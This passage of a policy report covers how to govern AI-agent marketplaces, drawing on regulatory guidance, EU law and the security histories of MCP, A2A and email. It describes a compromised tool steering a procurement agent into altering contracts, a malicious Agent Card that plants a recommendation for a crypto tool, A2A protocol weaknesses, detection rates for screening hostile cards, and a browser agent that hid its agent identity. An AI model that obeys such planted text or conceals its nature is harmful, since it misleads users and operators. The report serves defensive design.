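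Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 42 per cent had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers launch servers without a security review, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. Either way, an operator that checks a tool only when the tool joins the platform may soon be relying on an outdated result.

### What Microsoft offers

Large companies can buy tools to keep track of their agents. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists several from Microsoft, based on the company's own descriptions. Microsoft's Agent 365 gives each agent a unique identity in Entra, which many businesses use to manage employees' accounts. An inventory in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets administrators find agents with no accountable owner. Microsoft Defender has a dashboard for identity security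 and a score for identity risk.

Microsoft describes what a customer can buy, but not how many customers use it or what they do when they find an agent without an owner. This kind of inventory also covers only the customer's own agents, so a buyer can use it to find out who is responsible for its purchasing agent, but not who is responsible for the seller's agent.

### Guidance written for those who deploy agents

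Several public bodies now advise organisations on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative the same year. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks in agentic applications.

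| Text | Legal force | What it asks where agents interact |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary | Limit each agent's tools and permissions, assess multi-agent risks, and agree responsibilities with outside suppliers |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Check permissions at each use, separate agents' environments, and avoid sharing keys between agents |
| NIST initiative | Voluntary standards in preparation | No demands yet; the work includes agent identity and security |
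| OWASP Top 10 | None | Secure the messages between agents, and cap how far one failure can spread |

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the voluntary framework. Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal force indirectly, when an operator writes it into the platform's terms or a court consults it in deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

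The Five Eyes agencies give the most cautious advice, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes the recommended approach as progressive, starting with lower-risk tasks. The agencies wrote the advice for government, critical infrastructure and industry, not for consumers. Taken literally, it would rule out a shopping agent that holds its owner's card details and home address.

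One of their scenarios shows why an accurate log may not be enough to reveal an attack. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log correctly records each action as the procurement agent's, so nothing looks wrong. To notice the attack, the company would have to check whether each action suited the agent's task, as well as who performed it.

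People who supervise capable agents tend to start approving everything, so IMDA's revised framework recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a reviewer who has approved 200 purchases in a row, each within two seconds, probably isn't reading them.

Most of this advice is for an organisation that deploys its own agents. IMDA describes agents that work in sequence, under a supervisor or in parallel, but treats these arrangements as ways for an organisation to divide its work. An operator can apply the advice to its own agents, but gets little help with governing agents that strangers deploy.

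The Australian government's study comes closer to an operator's needs. Reid and colleagues compare a shared platform to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two countries' regulators and air traffic control systems work under a common framework. A platform's conditions of entry could include duties to test agents and disclose information about them. The study offers these duties as options and does not recommend policy.

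### Which binding rules reach an operator

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them in their work. A marketplace generally counts as neither for agents that its users bring, but it becomes a supplier if it offers an agent under its own name. The Act's strictest duties include automatic logging, human oversight and a means of stopping the system. These duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they could apply to a platform where agents screen job applicants but not to an ordinary second-hand market. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

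A transparency duty in the Act applies more widely. Suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The developer of a seller's agent must therefore make sure a human buyer knows the agent is AI, but has no such duty when the buyer is also an agent.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms whether their users are people or agents. A marketplace must collect traders' names, contact details and payment accounts before letting them sell to consumers. It must also give reasons when it suspends an account and disclose the main criteria behind its recommendations. A platform may not use software alone to decide a user's complaint about a suspension, so one that punishes agents automatically needs staff who can review its decisions. Small companies are exempt from several of these duties,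 and the identity check does not cover private sellers.

Contract law already allows software to make binding deals. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. Companies have had little success blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a false statement its website's chatbot made about refunds. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

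Contract law can also restrict an operator. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trader that had gained, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. An operator that wants to offer a cooling-off period or undo faulty sales should therefore reserve that power in its terms before launch.

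In the same case, the court had to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake. It looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the trading program, which always gave the same output for the same input. This test is hard to apply to an agent running on a language model, because nobody wrote its decisions in advance.

Competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but sellers who independently observe and match each other's prices generally do not break it. Messages on a platform can determine whether matching prices is legal. In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a notice about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies aware of the notice could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. The ruling did not address whether a company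 is aware of a message that only its AI agent has read.

The rules on compensation for harm are less complete. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for losses from a bad deal. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Data protection law also applies when an agent handles personal data, and Inside Global Tech reports that regulators in France, the United Kingdom and Spain have published on agentic AI.

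Operators also have some legal power to exclude agents. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that Comet probably needed Amazon's permission, as well as the customers', to enter customers' accounts. The order gave operators an argument for excluding agents, but an appeals court suspended it later that month, so their right to do so is not settled.

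### Who has which duty

The guidance and law examined here divide duties as follows. The guidance entries for the operator come mainly from Reid and colleagues, because the official texts contain little about that role. The legal entries are examples, mostly from EU law.

| Party | What guidance asks | What the law can require |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build in logs, access limits and a way to stop the agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; pay for certain damage from a defective product |
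| Deploying organisation | Make someone responsible for each agent; have people approve irreversible actions | Honour the deals its agents make; avoid price-fixing; protect personal data |
| Operator | Set common terms, handle disputes, and monitor patterns across participants | Identify traders; explain suspensions and recommendations; follow its own terms |
| Standards body | Agree common formats for identity, messages and logs | No specific duty |
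| No one | Issue identities that every platform accepts; keep reputations that follow a trader between platforms; stop failures that cross platforms | No specific duty |

An operator can issue identities for its own platform, but other platforms need not recognise them. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the early days of website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, began issuing the certificates it requires. No comparable body issues identities to agents, and no one has both the standing and the funding to create one. Without a central body, no one can reliably tell everyone that an identity is no longer valid.

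The same gap lets a seller banned from one marketplace start again on another with a blank record. The new marketplace's operator may be unable to link the accounts, and the original operator has little reason to help a competitor.

Stopping a failure across platforms is harder still. Suppose a skill registry distributes a harmful skill to agents on five platforms. Each operator can suspend the affected agents only on its own platform. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and Reid and colleagues regard these as the obvious model. But it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt and interrupted other companies' business.

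### Binding rules now or later

Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. The way agents identify themselves supports this view, because websites can more easily block an agent that announces itself than one that looks like an ordinary browser. Voluntary disclosure can therefore put honest developers at a disadvantage. A rule that binds all developers would remove that disadvantage if it were enforced. Binding rules can also protect people who never agreed to a platform's terms, such as the model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch.

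The main objection is that rules written now could lock in immature designs. For example, the first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision recommended dynamic client registration. By November 2025, MCP's designers preferred another method and kept dynamic registration mainly for compatibility with older software. Zhou and colleagues then found flaws related to dynamic registration on nearly every server they tested. A law that had copied the March recommendation would have required a method that MCP's designers demoted eight months later. Voluntary guidance is easier to correct, as Singapore showed by revising its framework after four months.

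This objection is strong against rules that prescribe a particular technique, but much weaker against rules that assign responsibility. A law could require every agent that sells to the public to have an identifiable person or company behind it, without specifying how the platform checks. Meta's new terms for Moltbook made users responsible for their agents without relying on a particular protocol. But under such general rules, a small operator may not learn whether its identity check was good enough until a regulator or court decides.

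The EU tries to reduce that uncertainty by combining the two approaches. The AI Act sets the required result, and standards bodies describe a method for achieving it. Companies that follow the method are presumed to comply. The method can then change without a new law, but the law depends on the standards being ready. The standards were late, which was a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

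## What has to be built before launch: evidence from later repairs

While technical standards remain unfinished, operators have to decide for themselves which controls to build before launch and which can wait. Each control costs money before the platform has any users, so operators are tempted to wait.

Two works argue against waiting. Ruan holds that institutional design works best before social patterns "calcify", and therefore regards the OpenClaw ecosystem's present simplicity as an advantage. Joshi and Shukla, in *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, argue that adding governance to a finished system fails. They report 40 per cent fewer safety incidents in three deployments with built-in monitoring agents than in systems with conventional outside monitoring. But neither work tests the effect of timing. Ruan reasons from sociological theory, while Joshi and Shukla compared two kinds of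 monitoring rather than the same kind introduced early and late. Their deployments were in healthcare, finance and law, and none was a shared platform.

Protocols that launched without a safeguard and gained it later are a better test.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP did not require authentication when it began in November 2024 because it was mainly meant to connect a model to tools on the same computer, where the user already trusted the software. The repair dates below come from the change lists in Model Context Protocol (2025) and its later revisions, and from a timeline by Zhou and colleagues.

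| Revision | What was missing | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A common way to authorise access to a remote server | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | A link between a token and the server it was for, so a malicious server could obtain tokens for another | Requests that name the intended server |
| 25 November 2025 | A way to ask for permissions gradually, and a safer way for unknown programs to register | Both |
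| 28 July 2026 | Firm links between credentials and the authorisation server that issued them | Checks on the issuer, and a policy for retiring old features |

The specification therefore improved quickly, but servers were slow to adopt the changes. Two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented. In May 2026, fourteen months after the framework appeared, only 30 per cent of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues had found used OAuth. Their count does not show when the others went online, so some may predate the framework. Others may have ignored it because authorisation is still optional. By then, according to Padilla, one search service listed more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints, and nobody could make all their owners upgrade.

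### Signatures on Agent Cards

When Google released A2A in April 2025, an Agent Card had no field for a signature. Version 0.3 added one on 30 July 2025 but did not fully specify how to produce and check it. Version 1.0 filled that gap around March 2026. It also changed the message format, and Ghumare notes that this broke every program written to read version 0.3. The official JavaScript toolkit for version 1.0 was not ready until 22 July, four months after the specification.

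Signing is still voluntary, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unsigned card fully conforms to the specification. The number of signed cards is unknown. Pico (2026), in *Your Agent Card is Naked*, wrote in May that every card in production was unsigned, but this was a vendor's sales argument, not a count. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, but did not report how many were signed. The search would have missed cards on private networks, but 310 is still a small number for a protocol that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organisations support.

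Two human reviewers judged one of the 310 cards malicious. The card contained ordinary marketing claims but also told agents that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. Signing the card would not have stopped this sentence from influencing a model.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies eleven weaknesses that would remain even if everyone followed the specification and turned on every optional safeguard, including signatures. For example, a conversation has no recorded owner, so another authenticated client that obtains its identifier can add tasks to it and read its contents. Identity verification also covers only one step of a delegation. If a shopping agent asks a helper to contact a bank, the bank can verify the helper but not the customer. These findings come from analysing the specification, not from attacks on running systems.

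The first weakness is easier to repair because a server's developer can fix it alone, by recording which client opened each conversation and refusing other clients access to it. Fixing the second requires changing every program along the chain.

### What email needed

Email shows how long it can take to add security after launch. SMTP, the standard for transferring mail, dates from 1982 and let any computer claim to send mail from any address. SPF, which lets a domain list the computers allowed to send its mail, was published in 2006. DKIM, which adds a signature, followed in 2007. DMARC, which lets a domain tell recipients how to treat mail that fails those checks, followed in 2015. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) found a DMARC policy on 1.1 per cent of more than 700,000 mail servers.

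Large email providers had more success by requiring authentication than the specifications had alone. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses, and later reported a 75 per cent drop in the unauthenticated messages its users received. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to use all three measures.

A platform operator is more like Gmail than like a protocol's designers because it can refuse anyone who does not comply, as Meta reportedly did with unverified owners after buying Moltbook. An operator can therefore add many safeguards later if it is willing to interrupt all its users, so the claim that safeguards must be present from the outset is too strong. However, the operator cannot recover facts that nobody recorded at the time.

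### What is hard to add and what can wait

A measure is hard to add later if many independent parties have to change their software, or if it needs information from before it was added. Five measures fit this description. Each makes the ones after it more useful, so the order matters.

1. *Identity tied to a principal.* Existing accounts may have no known owner, and some of those responsible for past harm will have left before the check begins.
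2. *Action formats.* Every agent that trades on the platform relies on them. Adding a new action is fairly easy if agents can look up the current list, as in Magentic Marketplace, but changing the meaning of an existing action can break agents that worked before.
3. *Authoritative records of ownership and state.* The platform needs one answer to who owns an item, whether it is reserved and which limit currently applies. If sellers have kept this information in private messages, the operator must first reconcile conflicting promises.
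4. *Signed logs.* A signature added today can show that an old entry has not changed since today, but not that it was accurate before.
5. *The right to suspend an agent or reverse a deal.* The power has to exist in both the software and the terms. Quoine had the software to reverse trades, but its terms did not allow it.

The protocol histories directly support the first two. The case for the other three relies more on reasoning and on individual failures, such as the double sales in BazaarBench.

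Fees, thresholds, ranking and penalties are easier to change because the operator can adjust them without anyone else rewriting software, as Moltbook did with its limits on new agents. But the operator can only adjust mechanisms it has already built. For example, it can raise a deposit from $20 to $65 with one edit only if it already has a way to collect money from every account.

An operator can also add content checks after launch. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had language models screen the 310 cards before any agent used them. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 cards that the reviewers had found suspicious or malicious, along with 14 of the 282 harmless ones. On a separate set of 260 invented hostile cards, detection rates ranged from 26 to 92 per cent across nine models. An operator whose model performs poorly can switch to another without asking anyone to change a card.

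### One camera and two buyers

Suppose Ana's agent lists a used camera. Ben's agent offers $200 and Ana's agent accepts. Ten minutes later, Carla's agent offers $210 and Ana's agent accepts that too. Seven layers of control would apply to this sale.

| Layer | Failure it stops | Who is responsible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A banned seller returns under a new name | The operator, using an outside identity checker | A fee per person; some people lack documents |
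| Spending limit | Ben's agent commits more than he allowed | Ben sets it and his payment provider enforces it | A good offer above the limit has to wait for Ben |
| Reservation | Ana's agent sells the camera twice | The operator | Ana loses the extra $10 |
| Held payment | Ana keeps the money and sends nothing | A payment provider | A fee, and several days' wait for Ana |
| Delivery check | Ana's agent confirms the sale before the camera arrives | The courier for arrival, Ben for condition | Ben's time, or an inspector's fee |
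| Record | Someone later denies or alters what happened | The operator, while other parties keep copies | Storage, and less privacy |
| Dispute | Ben has to pay for a scratched camera described as "like new" | A human reviewer, with an outside appeal | Staff time |

Before Ana's agent can list the camera, the operator links her account to a verified person and gives the camera its own entry in the ownership record. When Ben's agent offers $200, his payment provider checks the amount against his current limit of $220. This check caps what he pays, but $200 could still be too much for the camera.

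The reservation has to take effect in the same step as the acceptance. If the software first checked that the camera was free and marked it as reserved a second later, two acceptances could go through in that second. Once Ben has the reservation, the software refuses the acceptance of Carla's offer and can put her on a waiting list. Ben must then pay by a deadline of, say, 30 minutes, because without one his agent could block the camera indefinitely.

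The operator could let Ana cancel by paying Ben $15. She would then lose $5 by switching to Carla for an extra $10, but switching to a buyer who offered $250 would still be worthwhile. The operator can adjust the $15 fee after launch, but it has no effect unless the platform already tracks reservations.

Ben's $200 goes to a payment provider, which releases it to Ana after delivery and a two-day inspection period. The courier's scan shows that a parcel arrived, but not that it contained a working camera. An independent inspection could establish whether it did, but a $25 fee would be an eighth of the price, so the operator might reserve inspections for expensive goods.

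The signed log contains both offers, the first acceptance, the refusal of the second, the payment and the courier's scan. If Ben complains about a scratched lens, a reviewer can compare his photographs with the listing, but the log cannot show whether the scratch was there before shipping. If a review costs $20 and three sales in 100 lead to one, reviews add an average of 60 cents per sale.

If the reservation is removed and the other six layers stay, both acceptances pass every remaining check, because all three people are verified and both buyers are within their limits. The payment provider holds $410 for one camera, and the log accurately records two valid sales. Ana sends the camera to Carla. Ben gets his $200 back when the delivery deadline passes, perhaps a week later, but by then he may have missed another camera at the same price. If the provider didn't hold payments either, Ben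 would have to recover his $200 from Ana.

Removing only the identity check also makes the reservation ineffective. Ana could list the same camera from two accounts, and the platform would record two cameras and let two buyers reserve one each. The held payment would still protect the buyers' money, but if the operator suspended one account, Ana could keep using the other. The operator could compare serial numbers, though many second-hand goods have none.

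### A staged launch

None of the experiments tested all seven layers together, and an operator cannot foresee how the layers will interact with strangers' agents. The operator can limit the damage from what it has missed by opening the platform in stages.

The first stage is joint testing in a sandbox, with invented money and agents from several developers, including some hostile ones. The tests should include two simultaneous acceptances, a payment that fails halfway, a spending limit that falls during a negotiation and a listing that contains a prompt injection. As with attack tests, a clean result does not prove that failures never happen. Even after 1,000 flawless test sales, a market with 10,000 daily sales could still have up to 30 failures a day.

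The next stage uses real money but limits the number of participants, the number of sales and the value of each. The largest possible loss from failed sales is roughly

sales per day × maximum value per sale × days until someone notices.

With 100 sales a day, a maximum of $50 per sale and three days to notice a fault, the loss cannot exceed $15,000. Before this stage begins, the operator should decide what results would justify higher limits. Completion rates are a poor test, as BazaarBench showed. Checking a random sample of delivered goods would reveal more.

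Monitoring has to cover the whole population of agents as well as individual accounts. Fifty agents that send the same message, choose the same seller or raise prices together may each be following the rules. The operator should track how far messages spread, how concentrated sales are and how prices move across competing sellers. These patterns justify an investigation but don't prove wrongdoing, because agents running on the same model may make the same choice independently.

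An automatic pause gives investigators time. For instance, if refused double sales rise to five times their normal rate within ten minutes, the software could stop new acceptances while still allowing deliveries, refunds and complaints. A pause should start with as little as possible, such as one action or one faulty tool, before extending to the whole market. An attacker might trigger a pause to hurt a rival, so each pause should end after a fixed time unless a named person extends it and records a reason.

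The rules also need a procedure for change. Each version should have a number and a start date, and the log should show which version applied to each action. The Model Context Protocol now requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. A platform could use a similar notice period for ordinary changes and let emergency repairs take effect immediately but expire unless someone confirms them.

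Participants also need a way to challenge the operator. A suspended user should be able to appeal to a person who did not make the original decision, and to argue that the software misapplied the rule or that the rule itself was faulty. If the operator is a party to the dispute, an outsider should decide. The reviewer needs a copy of the record that the operator does not control, because a cheating host like the one in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town could otherwise delete the evidence.

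### Mistakes, small developers, delay and power

Building early can entrench a mistake. By May 2026, 46 per cent of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found advertised dynamic client registration, which MCP's designers had already demoted. The designers formally deprecated it in July, but under the new policy it will remain in the specification until at least July 2027. The July revision, the largest since launch according to Model Context Protocol (2026), also removed sessions, which had been a basic part of how remote connections worked.

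But leaving out a safeguard also creates habits that are hard to change, as the servers without authentication show. An operator, like a lawmaker, can reduce both risks by requiring a safeguard's function while allowing its method to change. If each credential states which verification method its issuer used, the platform can accept both the old and new methods during a transition. Attackers can choose the weaker method during that time, so the old one needs an end date.

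Small developers are right to worry about fixed costs. If joining a platform takes $5,000 of work, a developer with 100 users pays $50 per user, while one with 100,000 pays 5 cents. Even willing developers make errors. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated report, found Agent Cards from 65 organisations in its catalogue, but software that follows the specification could read only ten. The report attributes this to the lack of an automatic check when a developer publishes a card. The operator could provide such a check, a free test environment and ready-made code for signing. It could also admit newcomers with low trading limits and require a costly audit only when they want higher limits.

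The delay that controls add depends on the layer. Ordinary software can check a limit or a reservation almost instantly. GPT-5.5 took between four and five seconds to screen each card, and a directory has to screen a card only when it is new or has changed. Holding payments adds much more delay, since a seller may wait a week for money they need now. The operator could shorten the wait for sellers with a good record, but some may build up that record in order to exploit it. Human approval is also slow, and on most platforms it makes sense only for large or irreversible actions.

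The concern about the operator's power is harder to answer, because almost every layer adds to that power. An operator that verifies identities, holds payments, keeps the log, ranks sellers and judges disputes can ruin a business that depends on the platform. It helps to have an outside body verify identities, a payment provider hold the money, and members keep copies of the log. Each additional party is another possible point of failure and charges for its work, so a small marketplace may not be able to afford them all. It should prioritize independent copies of the log and an outside appeal, since without them its members would struggle to prove that the operator had abused its other powers.
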